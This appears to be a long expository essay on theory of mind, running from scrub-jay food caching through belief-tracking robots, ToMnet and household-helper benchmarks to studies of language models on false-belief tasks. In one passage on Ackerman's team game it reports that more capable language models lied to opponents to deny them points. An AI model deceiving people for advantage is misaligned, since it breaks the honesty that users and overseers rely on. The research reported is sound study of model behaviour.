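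The jays that had both watched and stolen moved many of their worms to new hiding places if another bird had seen them hide the worms the first time. In the first run of the experiment, they moved 44% of the worms they dug up if they had been watched while hiding them, and 6% if they had hidden them in private. Jays that had stolen without watching behaved similarly, but those that had never stolen moved hardly any worms in either condition. So this behaviour depended on having stolen. In the subtitle of *Social cognition by food-caching corvids*, Clayton, Dally and Emery (2007) describe the jay as "a natural psychologist". On this interpretation, a jay that has stolen from others realises that a watching bird may be planning to steal from it.

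This test is less strict than Heyes's, because stealing could have taught the jays things other than how a thief thinks. van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk (2012), in *Corvid Re-Caching without ‘Theory of Mind’*, suggest that only the thieves had learned that trays can move between cages. A bird in the next cage would then worry them, while a jay that had never stolen would assume that its neighbour couldn't reach its worms.

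Van der Vaart and colleagues also wrote a computer program that simulates a jay. The program has no way to represent what another bird sees, knows or intends. It has a memory for hiding places, a preference for hiding food far from onlookers, and a few rules about stress. Being watched is stressful, so the simulated bird often digs up a worm it has just hidden and puts it somewhere else. It therefore remembers hiding food in more places than actually contain any. When it comes back later, it searches some of the empty places and fails to find a worm, which is also stressful. Whenever it does find a worm, it calculates a risk for that tray:

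risk = strength of its memories of failed searches / strength of its memories of all searches

If the risk is above 0.6, it hides the worm again. For example, if its memories of failures have a total strength of 7 and its memories of successes a total strength of 3, the risk is 0.7, so it moves the worm.

Like real jays, the simulated birds moved more worms after being watched than after hiding them in private. They also moved more after a dominant bird had watched than after a subordinate one had, and they moved a larger share of the worms hidden near the onlooker than of those hidden farther away. Yet when they recovered the food, they had no record of whether they had been watched. Van der Vaart and colleagues had chosen some of the program's numbers to fit data from real jays, so some resemblance was expected. They also did not simulate the comparison between thieves and other birds.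 But a single mechanism produced all three patterns, and it contained neither beliefs about minds nor a rule about what thieves do.

Real jays probably don't work like this. In *Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress*, Thom and Clayton (2013) again found that jays prefer to move food they hid while being watched, but found no evidence that stress makes jays hide more. Even if it gets the mechanism wrong, van der Vaart and colleagues' program can still show that these results could come about without reasoning about minds. They never claimed to show that jays don't reason about minds.

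### Experience as evidence and as a condition

In Heyes's test, experimenters control what the subject has experienced so that they can rule out other explanations of a right answer. This is easy to confuse with the role experience had for Dretske, who thought a history of learning was part of what makes a state a belief. A teacher who wants to know whether her pupils understand long division sets them sums they haven't seen, because a pupil who has seen a sum may simply remember the answer. But that pupil may also understand division. The teacher needs new sums to find out who understands, but a pupil can understand division without the sums being new.

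The same is true of the infants. In five minutes they learned something about a cloth, and their eye movements suggested that they could combine it with whatever they already understood about seeing. That understanding could have been innate or learned.

Engineers could even write a program that passes. Suppose they have the hand-coded robot hold any unfamiliar blindfold over its own camera, check whether the picture goes dark, and store the result with the blindfold's colour. If Sally later puts on a blindfold of that colour, the robot uses the stored result to decide whether to update her record when the marble moves. It will answer correctly for either kind of blindfold, although its engineers didn't know which colour was opaque and it has never seen anyone else wear one.

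This robot has learned a fact about a blindfold, but its engineers programmed the step from what its own camera can see to what Sally can see. The trained robot might well fail the same test if nobody in its thousands of training scenes wore a blindfold. So passing the test shows that a system wasn't given the answer in advance, but not whether it learned the capacity that produced the answer.

### Looking inside

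Researchers can't read a chimpanzee's rules, but engineers can read a hand-written program. Inspecting the simulated jay's program settles at once that the bird has no record of what others know, which no amount of watching it move worms could have done. (Trained networks are harder to read, and researchers have had to develop special methods to look for such records in language models.)

Engineers can also change a state and see what happens. Suppose a more capable robot predicts where Sally will look, what she will tell Anne, and whether she will be surprised when she opens the basket. An engineer changes the robot's entry for Sally from "basket" to "drawer" and nothing else. If all three predictions change to match, they depend on the same state. If only the first changes, the robot probably uses a separate rule for each.

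A shared state also makes a system simpler. If Sally can form a belief about the marble in six ways and act on it in five, a robot with a separate rule for every combination needs 6 × 5 = 30 rules. If the robot connects them through a single state representing her belief, it needs only 6 + 5 = 11 links, and a new way of forming the belief adds one link instead of five rules.

Povinelli and Vonk would not be satisfied with this. They agree that chimpanzees have states between what they observe and what they predict, and that some data could in principle favour a representation of mental states. But this intermediate state might represent a category of behaviour. For instance, the hand-coded robot's entry might mean only that Sally last faced the marble when it was in the basket.

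That reading becomes less plausible as the state takes on more of the role of a belief. Sally could see the marble go into the drawer, hear about it on the phone, read a note, or work it out because the drawer rattles. The obvious thing these different events have in common is that each leaves her believing the marble is in the drawer. What she does next also depends on what she wants. If she is avoiding the marble because Anne has covered it in glue, she will stay away from the drawer, and the rule that people look for things where they last saw them gives the wrong prediction.

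A robot could also reason backwards from behaviour to belief. If Sally comes in and walks straight to the box, the robot might conclude that she had peeked, change its entry for her to "box", and predict that she is about to accuse Anne of moving her marble. It would then treat its observations as evidence about Sally that could be misleading, as Al does with Bert.

A sceptic can reply that all this is still just a very long rule about behaviour. The psychologist William Baum made a similar point about people in a commentary on Heyes's paper. He wrote that children, like chimpanzees, have to learn from observable cues, and "unless you believe in ESP, there is no other way". He concluded that theory of mind is not a useful idea for a science of behaviour. One could equally conclude that representing beliefs requires only handling observable cues in the right way. The rule h(o) = g(f(o)) matches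 the predictions of someone who attributes beliefs, but a system that applies it by first working out f(o) and then applying g to the result also takes the middle step.

Length alone isn't enough, though. Block's machine stores an enormous number of answers, but each is separate from the rest, so nothing in it plays the role of Sally's belief. Functionalists would consider a state that tracks that role in Sally a good candidate for a representation of her belief. Searle could accept every detail of the robot's organisation and still deny that its states are about anything. Neither Heyes's test nor inspecting the program would settle that disagreement.

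If organisation is what counts, there may be no exact point at which a rule becomes an understanding of belief. The original hand-coded robot is near the bottom of the scale, because its entry for Sally is little more than one of Apperly and Butterfill's registrations and is used for only one kind of prediction. Kano and colleagues accept that their apes may have had nothing richer. To move the robot up the scale, engineers would have to connect the entry to phone calls, notes and Sally's wishes, either by writing more rules or by training the robot.

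## What have robots built to track beliefs actually done?

Engineers have tried writing rules that track what people believe and training networks to do it. The early systems were mostly hand-coded. In the 1990s a group at MIT built a humanoid robot called Cog. Brian Scassellati, who worked on Cog, described in *Theory of Mind for a Humanoid Robot* (2002) how such a robot might come to attribute beliefs. He based his design on models of infants by two psychologists, Alan Leslie and Simon Baron-Cohen. In Baron-Cohen's model, an infant can pick out things that move with a purpose, and can detect eyes and where they are pointing. She combines these abilities to work out that she and her mother are attending to the same thing, and this shared attention later helps her attribute beliefs.

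Scassellati got the basic abilities working on Cog. The robot could find faces and eyes, and it used hand-written rules about how objects normally move to distinguish things that moved by themselves from things that had been pushed. It learned to point at objects by trying, seeing where its arm ended up and correcting the error, but engineers supplied most of its knowledge of people. The part that would attribute beliefs remained a plan, so Cog was never able to take the Sally–Anne task.

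### Leonardo's copies of other people

Leonardo, a small furry robot from the MIT Media Lab, got further. Cynthia Breazeal, Jesse Gray and Matt Berlin described it in *An Embodied Cognition Approach to Mindreading Skills for Socially Intelligent Robots* (2009). Cameras tracked markers on people and objects, so the robot didn't have to recognise a marble or a face itself. Leonardo's code used the tracking data to record where everything was. For each person in the room, the robot ran a separate copy of this code, but gave it only data about what that person could have seen.

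This is a version of the simulation theory, since Leonardo used its own machinery as a model of someone else's. The engineers wrote no special rule about false beliefs. A false belief appears in a person's record whenever her copy of the code misses a report that Leonardo's own copy receives. In the Sally–Anne task, the records would change like this:

| What happens | What reaches Sally's copy | Leonardo's own record | Sally's record |
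|---|---|---|---|
| Sally puts the marble in the basket | The marble is in the basket | Basket | Basket |
| Sally goes out | Nothing about the marble | Basket | Basket |
| Anne moves the marble to the box | Nothing, because Sally can't see it | Box | Basket |
| Sally comes back | The basket and the box are there, both closed | Box | Basket |
| Sally opens the basket | The basket is empty | Box | No longer the basket |

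Leonardo could also run its own planning code on its record of another person's beliefs. Suppose Sally is pulling at the lid of the locked basket. Leonardo can look for a goal that would explain this if her beliefs were true, and infer that she wants the marble. It can then help her get the marble out of the box, even though she has shown no interest in the box.

Breazeal, Gray and Berlin used snacks to test whether their robot, Leonardo, could track people's beliefs. Two people saw chips go into one box and cookies into another. One of them left, and the other swapped the snacks and locked both boxes. When the person who had left came back and tried to open the box that had held the chips, Leonardo helped him get chips, although that box now contained cookies. If the person who had made the swap tried the same box, Leonardo helped him get cookies.

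Leonardo used a single record of a person's beliefs both to explain what that person was doing and to decide how to help. That is well beyond a robot whose record for Sally only produces the word "basket". But Leonardo was demonstrated with a few known objects in a laboratory full of cameras, and it worked out where people believed things were only from what those people could see. If Anne had phoned Sally to tell her about the box, Leonardo's record for Sally would still have been "basket".

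### Robots that simulate the next move

Alan Winfield's robots also use simulation, but for the simpler task of choosing their next action. Each robot carries a simulator that models the robot, its surroundings and the other robots nearby. Before it moves, the robot tests the possible actions in the simulator and chooses the one with the best result. The simulation typically has the other robots keep moving as they are.

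In a 2014 experiment by Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu, one of these robots tried to stop another, which stood in for a person, from driving into a hole. It could stop a single robot by moving into its path. When two robots were in danger at once, it saved neither in 14 of 33 trials, because it kept reconsidering which one to help.

Winfield calls this kind of prediction an artificial theory of mind in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (2018). But the simulator represents only where the other robots will go, not what they know, so the rescuer would make the same prediction about a robot that had seen the hole and was about to brake. These robots don't have a theory of mind because they attribute no mental states, although their engineers could give them one by adding records like Leonardo's.

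### Working backwards from an action

Leonardo assumes that it knows what Sally has seen. Often an observer doesn't know this, and has to work out both what someone believes and what she wants from what she does. Inverse planning does this with Bayes' rule:

P(belief, goal | action) ∝ P(action | belief, goal) × P(belief, goal)

The term on the right is how likely that belief and goal were, together, before the person acted. The observer multiplies it by how likely the person would be to take that action if she had that belief and goal. The method is called "inverse" because the observer reasons from an action back to beliefs and goals, while planning goes from beliefs and goals to an action.

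Suppose there has always been a whistle in the box, and Anne has now moved the marble there too. Sally comes in and walks to the box. Before she moved, the robot gave an 80% chance that she wanted the marble and a 20% chance that she wanted the whistle. Separately, it gave a 10% chance that she had peeked while Anne moved the marble, and so believed it was in the box. It also assumes that, 95% of the time, people go to where they think the thing they want is.

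| What Sally wants | Where she thinks the marble is | Probability before | Probability of walking to the box | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marble | Basket | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.036 | 0.12 |
| Marble | Box | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.076 | 0.25 |
| Whistle | Basket | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.171 | 0.57 |
| Whistle | Box | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.019 | 0.06 |

The products add up to 0.302, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The robot should conclude that Sally probably wants the whistle and still has a false belief about the marble. The chance that she peeked has risen from 10% to about 31%. Without the whistle, she could only have wanted the marble, and the same walk to the box would have raised that chance to about 68%.

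Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum used this method to model how people interpret someone walking around looking for a food truck. Engineers write the list of possible beliefs and goals and build in the assumption that people act sensibly. The system then infers a particular person's beliefs and goals from what it observes. The method is therefore partly hand-coded, and it can't conclude that Sally wants something that isn't on the list.

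Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, had a language model write the list. In their task, someone looking for lunch walks past the turning for a Chinese restaurant he knows is open. He keeps going until he can see that a Japanese restaurant is closed, then goes back and eats at the Chinese one. He never goes to the Mexican restaurant, which is also open. The best explanation is that he likes Japanese food most, then Chinese, then Mexican.

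GPT-4o proposed 20 possible preferences and estimated how likely each move would be under each one. The system then used Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each preference was, given the moves. It gave the correct preference a probability of 48.4%. When GPT-4o judged the probabilities directly, it gave that preference 1.2%, less than the 5% it would have got if all 20 had been treated as equally likely. GPT-4o is an old model now, so the size of this gap is little evidence about current models. But the experiment shows that a hand-written inference method can use hypotheses that its engineers never wrote down.

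### Networks that learned to predict

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) wanted a system to learn to model others without engineers specifying how others think. They trained their network, ToMnet, on the movements of artificial agents in a grid of 11 × 11 squares. ToMnet has three parts. One summarises how an agent behaved in the past, another summarises what it has done so far in the current episode, and the third uses both summaries to predict what it will do next. The researchers did not give ToMnet the agents' goals or how far the agents could see, but its input did include the whole grid.

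The agents were neural networks too, trained by reinforcement learning. Each had a favourite among four coloured objects, but had to reach a star before consuming that object. In the main test of false beliefs, an agent could see only the 5 × 5 block of squares around it. When an agent stepped on the star, the objects occasionally changed places. Rabinowitz and colleagues used these swaps to build a version of the Sally–Anne task.

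1. An agent that likes the blue object sees it, but has to go past it to reach the star.
2. As the agent reaches the star, the blue object may change places with another one. If its old place is within two squares of the star, the agent can see that it has gone. If it is farther away, the agent can't.
3. ToMnet, which has seen the whole grid, predicts the agent's next move.

ToMnet correctly predicted that agents that had missed the swap would head back to where the blue object used to be. These agents were not in its training data, though they were the same kind as the 40 that were. Its predictions showed the same pattern even when no objects had changed places during training. Apparently it had learned from ordinary behaviour that what agents do depends on what has been in their view.

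A behaviour rule could explain much of this, since ToMnet might have learned only that distant changes don't affect an agent's next move. It also predicted that changes outside an agent's view would have some effect, so it hadn't learned exactly where the view ends. A hand-written rule about the 5 × 5 window would not make that mistake. But ToMnet predicted that agents who had missed a swap would later correct their course, which doesn't follow from a rule about distance alone.

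ToMnet could predict moves but couldn't report beliefs, so Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the agents to report where they "believed" each object was, and trained ToMnet to predict these reports. This worked, but it required direct access to the agents' "beliefs", which nobody has with people. Rabinowitz and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that people might get some of the same information from awareness of their own minds.

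Boyuan Chen, Carl Vondrick and Hod Lipson moved from grids to a physical robot in *Visual behavior modelling for robotic theory of mind* (2021). They programmed a small robot in a pen to drive towards a green circle if it could see one. Sometimes a tall red box hid a circle, and the robot went to another circle or stayed where it was. A second machine watched from above and learned to predict the robot's path as a picture. After about two hours, its predictions were right about 98% of the time, although nobody had programmed it with the rule that boxes block a robot's view.

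According to *ToP-ToM* (2023), the experiment included a false-belief test in which the observer and the robot had different views, and the observer did better on it than when their views were the same. This is good evidence that the observer had learned something about how the robot's position affects what it does. It is much less clear that the observer had learned anything about belief. A robot that can't see a circle behind a box doesn't know the circle is there, but it doesn't necessarily believe anything false. The robot was also following a simple programmed rule, so the observer could have predicted its behavior just by learning that rule.

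### Helping people in simulated homes

Recent systems usually start with a vision-language model, a network trained on enormous numbers of images and texts. This training data covers far more of human life than ToMnet's did. The newest tests require the models to help someone as well as predict what she'll do.

In *MindPower*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) built 590 scenes in two household simulators. In one, Alice puts an apple on the kitchen table and leaves. David moves it to the fridge, and Alice comes back and walks around. After watching the video, the model has to write its perceptions, its own beliefs and Alice's, and its desire, intention, decision and actions. The expected actions are to walk to the fridge, open it, pick up the apple and walk to Alice.

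The main score for actions is the percentage of the annotators' actions that the model also produced. GPT-4o scored 2.91 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 2.54. A small open model scored 0.22 before further training and 15.40 after it. People scored only 26.26, which suggests that the measure is too strict. For example, a robot that walked to the fridge, opened it and let Alice take the apple would have helped her but matched only half of the expected actions.

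Zhang and colleagues trained the small model first on the annotators' answers and then by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for resembling those answers. It scored 10.48 after the first stage alone, but only 0.40 after reinforcement learning alone. Nothing the model did in training affected what Alice did next, so by Butlin's standard this reinforcement learning would not have made it an agent. The test scenes were a random fifth of the same collection as the training scenes, so a model could improve its score by learning how these annotators described these simulated homes, without getting better at understanding people elsewhere.

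*MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, then made the test interactive by connecting models to the simulators as events unfolded. A model had to keep watching, step in when a person's false belief or unstated goal was getting in their way, and otherwise do nothing. If Alice wrongly thinks the apple is on the table but is busy reading, the robot should leave her alone. Reviewers watched recordings to judge whether the robot had completed the task.

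| System | Completed the task | Stepped in at the right time when someone needed help | Stayed silent when nobody did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.80% | 10.59% | 99.51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.25% | 0.00% | 86.61% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.00% | 12.05% | 94.27% |
| OneThinker | 0.00% | 0.00% | 100.00% |
| MindClaw | 14.36% | 35.71% | 99.90% |

OneThinker's perfect score for silence means very little because the model never acted in any scene. Most of the other models also tended not to act, though to a lesser degree.

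Zhang and colleagues built MindClaw for the task. It uses trained models to interpret the scene and choose actions, but its engineers added a table that records where each object is and where each person believes it is. This is very close to what Leonardo had in 2009. When the team removed the table, the share of completed tasks fell from 14.36% to zero.

That doesn't prove that a robot needs such a table, because the rest of MindClaw was designed to consult it. A robot designed differently might manage without one. But the models that had no table, and could keep track of people in whatever way they had learned in training, also did badly.

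MindClaw's rules are as explicit as those an engineer might write, but they were learned from experience. A language model compared successful and failed attempts and wrote down conditions for when to update the table, think about someone's beliefs or act. The system turned the most reliable of these conditions into fixed rules that apply automatically. Without these rules, MindClaw completed only 3.06% of tasks.

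These results come from simulated homes, and the newest models tested were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and, for one part of MindClaw, GPT-5.5. Later models may do better. In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test*, Ackerman (2026) found that recent language models match people at working out what others know in a text game, so the low scores don't show that language models lack this ability. But the game's text states who left the room and what moved while they were out. A household robot has to notice and remember these things, recognise when they matter, and locate objects such as the fridge.

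### Does learning help with new cases?

Leonardo's engineers didn't have to anticipate every scene, because the same code would update each person's record whenever an object moved. The robot could handle any object its cameras tracked, however many times it moved, but not a new *kind* of case, such as the phone call. Winfield's simulator would similarly be wrong about a robot that turned round without warning.

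Trained systems have limits too. ToMnet's predictions got worse when Rabinowitz and colleagues tested it on species of agent it had not trained on. The main tests used new individuals from familiar species, though *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) credits ToMnet with good generalisation to species it has never seen.

This happened in their simplest experiment, where each agent chose among five actions at random, but with its own fixed probabilities. In one species, nearly every agent had a single action that it almost always chose. In another, agents varied their actions much more. Someone who knows the species can calculate how likely an agent is to repeat an action after seeing it once:

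(1 + α) / (1 + 5α)

Here α is a number that is low for species with rigid habits. If it is 0.01, the answer is 1.01 / 1.05, or about 96%. If it is 3, the answer is 4 / 16, or 25%. ToMnet learned to give approximately the right answers for the species it was trained on, without being given the formula. When it was trained only on rigid agents, its predictions about varied ones were much too confident. A program with the formula written in and α set to 0.01 would give the same wrong answers, because it would make the same false assumption about the agents.

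Rabinowitz and colleagues fixed this by training ToMnet on both species together. It then learned to account for both and used an agent's past actions to identify its species. An engineer could also do this by hand, with a program that uses Bayes' rule to choose between the two values of α.

Learning does have an advantage when the engineers don't know what rule to write. ToMnet sorted one species of agent into two groups that Rabinowitz and colleagues hadn't known about. They then found that some of these agents explored by following the wall on their right and others the wall on their left. A programmer could have written a rule for this distinction, but only after someone had discovered it.

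So the experiments give little reason to think that a learned capacity generalises better just because it was learned. To test this, engineers could give one robot hand-written rules for beliefs that come from seeing, train another only on scenes where people believe what they see, and then have Anne phone Sally to say that she has moved the marble. The hand-coded robot would still predict that Sally will go to the basket, and nothing in the other robot's training would lead it to predict otherwise, since phone calls never made a difference there. A vision-language model might well get it right, but its training data includes many descriptions of phone calls.

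## What do language models learn about other minds?

Nobody programs language models with rules about false beliefs, so they are the clearest example of artificial systems whose understanding of other minds, if they have any, is learned.

Most of the learning happens in pretraining. The network reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and gives every possible next token a probability. An algorithm compares this prediction with the token that actually comes next. Suppose a story contains the words "David thinks the wine is in the garage", and the model has read as far as "in the". If it gives "garage" a probability of p, its error is

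−log₂ p

A probability of 0.25 gives an error of 2, and a probability of 0.5 gives an error of 1. The algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce this error over billions or trillions of tokens. Developers then tune the model on far fewer examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce good answers. In preference tuning, the algorithm takes pairs of answers and makes the better one in each pair more probable relative to the other. Many recent models have also learned to write out their reasoning before they answer, through reinforcement learning.

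Reading may not count as experience. The text changes the model's weights, so the model learns in the same sense as the trained robot did, but it has never watched people. The deaf adults in Nicaragua were in almost the opposite situation, because they had watched people for decades but had few words for what people think. If a model could learn to understand false beliefs from text alone, that would suggest that language provides most of what a learner needs.

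People also learn about minds by reading, but someone who reads a soldier's memoirs has been frightened herself, whereas a model starts from random weights and has no such experience to draw on. Novels often state what their characters think, so the writer has already done much of the mindreading. A model might learn from this how beliefs work, or only how people write about them. For example, writers probably say "David thinks the wine is in the garage" mostly when David is wrong, because otherwise they would just say where the wine is.

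### Kosinski's tasks and Ullman's changes

In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged in language models as a by-product of their improving language skills. In the 2024 version of his study, he gave models forty new false-belief tasks. Each had eight short scenarios: one with a false belief, three similar ones in which the belief was true, and a reversed version of all four. A model solved a task only if it got all eight right, and guessing between two answers each time would succeed about once in 256 attempts. GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the tasks, while GPT-4 solved 75%, about the same as six-year-old children.

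Tomer Ullman had answered the first version of the study within weeks by making small changes to the stories. In one original story, a woman finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should believe it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 still predicted that she would believe it was full of chocolate. That answer fits the original story but not the changed one, in which she can see the popcorn. Ullman argued that failures like this should count for more than a good average score.

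Kosinski's true-belief scenarios partly answer this objection, because a model that always gave the usual ending would fail them. But the scenarios can't show that a model works out beliefs in situations unlike those in the classic stories. The tests are probably also in the training data by now, as Ackerman points out.

### Answering a question and acting on the answer

To avoid the familiar stories, Ackerman invented a game in which nobody asks the player what anyone believes. The player and a teammate, B, compete against C and D. The player reads about people entering and leaving a room and moving objects between containers, and then learns who will have to name the contents of one container. A right answer earns that person's team one point. Before that person answers, the player may tell someone what a container holds or ask someone, with a half-point penalty for either, or may pass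 without penalty.

In one scenario, B puts an apple in the bag and leaves. D moves the apple to the box and puts a ball in the bag. B must then say what is in the bag. If the player passes, B will say "apple" and the team will get nothing. If the player tells B about the ball, the team will get 1 point for the correct answer, minus 0.5 for telling B. But if B had stayed and seen the swap, the team would have earned the full point by passing and only half a point by telling B. To choose well, the player has to consider what B believes.

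Ackerman tested ten people and 28 language models released since May 2024. The people did well on every part of the game. The best models were nearly perfect when they could write out their reasoning first. When models had to answer without doing so, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on any part, while the best of the newer ones matched people at judging what others knew or believed.

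Two further tests help explain the failures. In the first, Ackerman replaced the story with a plain list of what each player knew or believed, but kept the rules and points the same. The table shows how often models that could not write out their reasoning chose correctly.

| What the player had to distinguish | With the story | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the player itself knew the answer | 53.2% | 91.9% |
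| Whether the teammate knew or had missed a change | 89.3% | 98.1% |
| Whether the teammate's belief was true or false | 64.3% | 97.4% |
| Whether the other person was a teammate or an opponent | 60.9% | 76.6% |

The models could evidently follow the rules, since they mostly acted well once they had the list. In the second test, six models read the original stories and answered one-word questions about them. When Ackerman asked what a teammate with a false belief thought was in the container (the Sally–Anne question), they were right 99.7% of the time.

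So a model may be able to say what B believes and still not use this when it chooses what to do. People sometimes do this too. A man who could tell you that his colleague is on holiday may still spend the morning wondering why she hasn't replied to his email. But the gap between stating beliefs and using them was wide in the models, which mostly erred by telling people things they didn't need to hear. Tuning may be partly responsible, since it rewards models for giving people information.

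The models that could write out their reasoning were much better at keeping quiet, and they also lied. A lie loses the team half a point, but if an opponent is about to give the right answer, it also denies the other team a full point. If the opponent is already wrong, the lie loses half a point for nothing. The more capable models tended to lie in the first case and pass in the second. The latest versions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lied less than their predecessors, which Ackerman thinks may be because they were trained to have good character.

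Models are better at acting on what they can infer about others when the prompt makes them infer it first. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues had models and people play the inspection game in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026). In each of 150 rounds, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while the employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a program that adapted to what the employee seemed to expect. On a scale from 0 to 1, people scored 0.545 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.371. When the prompt told GPT-4.1 to predict the employer's move before choosing its own, its score rose to 0.556 with no change to its weights. GPT-5, which already reasons before it answers, scored 0.533 without such a prompt, about the same as people.

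Sohail and colleagues also tested GPT-5 at rock-paper-scissors, with the letters J, Q and Z in place of the usual names. It played programs that reasoned at three depths. The simplest did not model the other player, and the most sophisticated anticipated that the other player would try to predict it. GPT-5 beat the human average against all three. People did slightly worse as the programs became more sophisticated, while GPT-5 did better.

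The contest wasn't quite fair, because people had three seconds to choose and GPT-5 had the history of the game in its prompt. Winning also doesn't show that GPT-5 thought about an opponent's mind, since its opponents were programs that followed regular patterns, and a good rule about those patterns would be enough to win. Sohail and colleagues also fitted mathematical models of reasoning to the choices. In rock-paper-scissors, the best fit for GPT-5 was a model of a player who reasons in several layers about what the other player expects, which is evidence that GPT-5's choices resemble those such reasoning would produce. In the inspection game, though, the best-fitting model underestimated how often GPT-5 changed its choice from one round to the next, predicting a change in about 43% of rounds when GPT-5 made one in 53%.

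### Knowing that one doesn't know

The first row of the table above concerns the player's own knowledge. Suppose the player puts a stapler in the bag and leaves the room while B and D stay. The player will have to say what is in it. D might have replaced the stapler, so according to Ackerman the player should give up half a point to ask B.

When they could not write out their reasoning, none of the 28 models did notably better than chance on these scenarios, and newer models did no better than older ones. A model's score on this part of the game was also unrelated to its scores on the other parts. With written reasoning, some recent models did as well as people.

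The scoring doesn't explain the models' failure, although passing is sometimes the sensible choice. If the probability that the stapler is still in the bag is p, passing earns p points on average and asking earns 0.5, so a player who thinks that people usually leave things alone should pass. But the models did ask, for the same points, when they read in the list that they had only a belief about the container. And when Ackerman asked them about their own knowledge with no points at stake, they were right only 61.5% of the time, compared with 95.0% for questions about what their teammate knew.

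The two cases differ in another way, so these models don't necessarily understand others better than themselves. When B misses a change, the story describes the change, and the model has to work out that B didn't see it. When the player misses one, the story leaves it out because the player wasn't there, so the model has to allow for events the text doesn't mention. That is an odd requirement for a network that has learned almost everything from what texts do mention. Children also find it hard, and Ackerman cites evidence that they develop a similar ability only after the age of five.

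Among models that succeeded by reasoning, those that wrote "I" in their reasoning did better, up to a point, than those that called the player "you". Reasoning that used "I" very often tended to consist of assertions that the model knew the answer.

These results bear on the moderate version of the simulation theory, according to which people must attribute a state to themselves before they project it onto anyone else. The newest models can judge that a teammate is ignorant, even when they can't write anything down, but they can't recognise their own ignorance under the same conditions. They therefore probably don't judge the teammate's ignorance by first recognising their own. A simulation theorist could reply that a model might still pretend to be in B's position without considering its own. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (Kim, Street and colleagues,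 2026) reports that, in three small models, the tendency to claim to have a mind is separate from ability on theory-of-mind tests.

### When the ability appears in training

Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved at intervals during training. Researchers can use them to test a model at earlier stages of its development, which they can't do with a child. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, tested checkpoints from the Pythia and Olmo2 model families. The largest Pythia model has about 12 billion weights and the largest Olmo2 model in the study about 13 billion, but the Pythia models were pretrained on 299 billion tokens and the Olmo2 models on between 3.9 and 5 trillion.

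In one of the stories, David puts some wine in the garage. Marta later moves it to the fridge, either while David is out (the false-belief condition) or while he watches (the true-belief condition). The last sentence breaks off before the location. It is either "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the", so that only the first mentions a belief. Rivière and colleagues didn't need the model to write an answer. They compared the probabilities it gave to the two places:

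log₂(p(start) / p(end))

Here "start" is the garage and "end" is the fridge. If the model gives the garage a probability of 0.4 and the fridge 0.1, the result is log₂ 4 = 2. A positive number means the model favors the garage, which is right only if David missed the move. The 192 passages also varied in which place they mentioned first.

Pythia models of every size stayed at about chance throughout. So did the smallest Olmo2 model, despite training on 4 trillion tokens. Only the two larger Olmo2 models improved, and only late in pretraining. Improvement therefore required both a large network and a great deal of text. A person who heard 20,000 words a day would need nearly 700,000 years to hear 5 trillion words. The adults in Nicaragua needed only a richer language and a couple of years to improve, though they had already spent their lives among people.

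Rivière and colleagues looked most closely at the largest Olmo2 model. Towards the end of pretraining, it suddenly got better at the false-belief passages that didn't mention a belief, and ended slightly above chance. At the same time, it got worse at the true-belief passages that said "David thinks". It had begun to favour the garage after the word "thinks", even though David had watched the wine go into the fridge. This is a reasonable pattern to learn from English if writers mostly use "thinks" of people who are wrong, but it is a poor guide to what David believes.

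Rivière and colleagues then changed the last sentence to "Marta thinks the wine is in the". Marta moved the wine herself, so she must know that it is in the fridge, but the model favoured the garage. It was more likely to choose the garage for Marta when David had missed the move, as though she shared his false belief.

Other questions concerned only the facts. The model learned to say where the wine was at the beginning and end of the story earlier than it learned to answer questions about beliefs, and it did so more accurately. We would expect this order if understanding beliefs depends on understanding events. But when asked who had put the wine in the garage, the model favored Marta over David. It is hard to see how the model could work out what David believed, and why, without tracking that he had put the wine there.

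Later tuning helped with the false-belief passages that didn't mention a belief, but it did not remove the mistake about "thinks". Rivière and colleagues conclude that text can make a model sensitive to what people believe, but that it wasn't enough to give these models a robust ability.

### Heads that handle beliefs

Behaviour at a checkpoint doesn't reveal which parts of the network produced it. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked for those parts in several models, including Pythia-1B, which has about a billion weights. They used an AI system, also called Mechanist, that proposes hypotheses about how other models work and runs experiments to test them. It examined attention heads, which carry information from earlier words in a text to later ones.

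The prompts were very short. In one, James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, and the model has to answer either where it really is (New Jersey) or where James thinks it is. Pythia-1B answered the question about James correctly 86% of the time. When Mechanist switched off a single head in the fourth layer, this fell to 34%, while answers about reality hardly changed. Switching off three other heads lowered accuracy about reality from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy about James to 100%. Switching off randomly chosen heads made little difference. The two sets of heads seem to compete, with one favouring James's belief and the other what the model has learned about the world.

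The ability to answer questions about James was already strong after 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, while the ability to set his belief aside developed more gradually. As each ability grew, switching off the attention heads associated with it had a larger effect. Wang and colleagues describe this as a theory of how models form beliefs and infer those of others.

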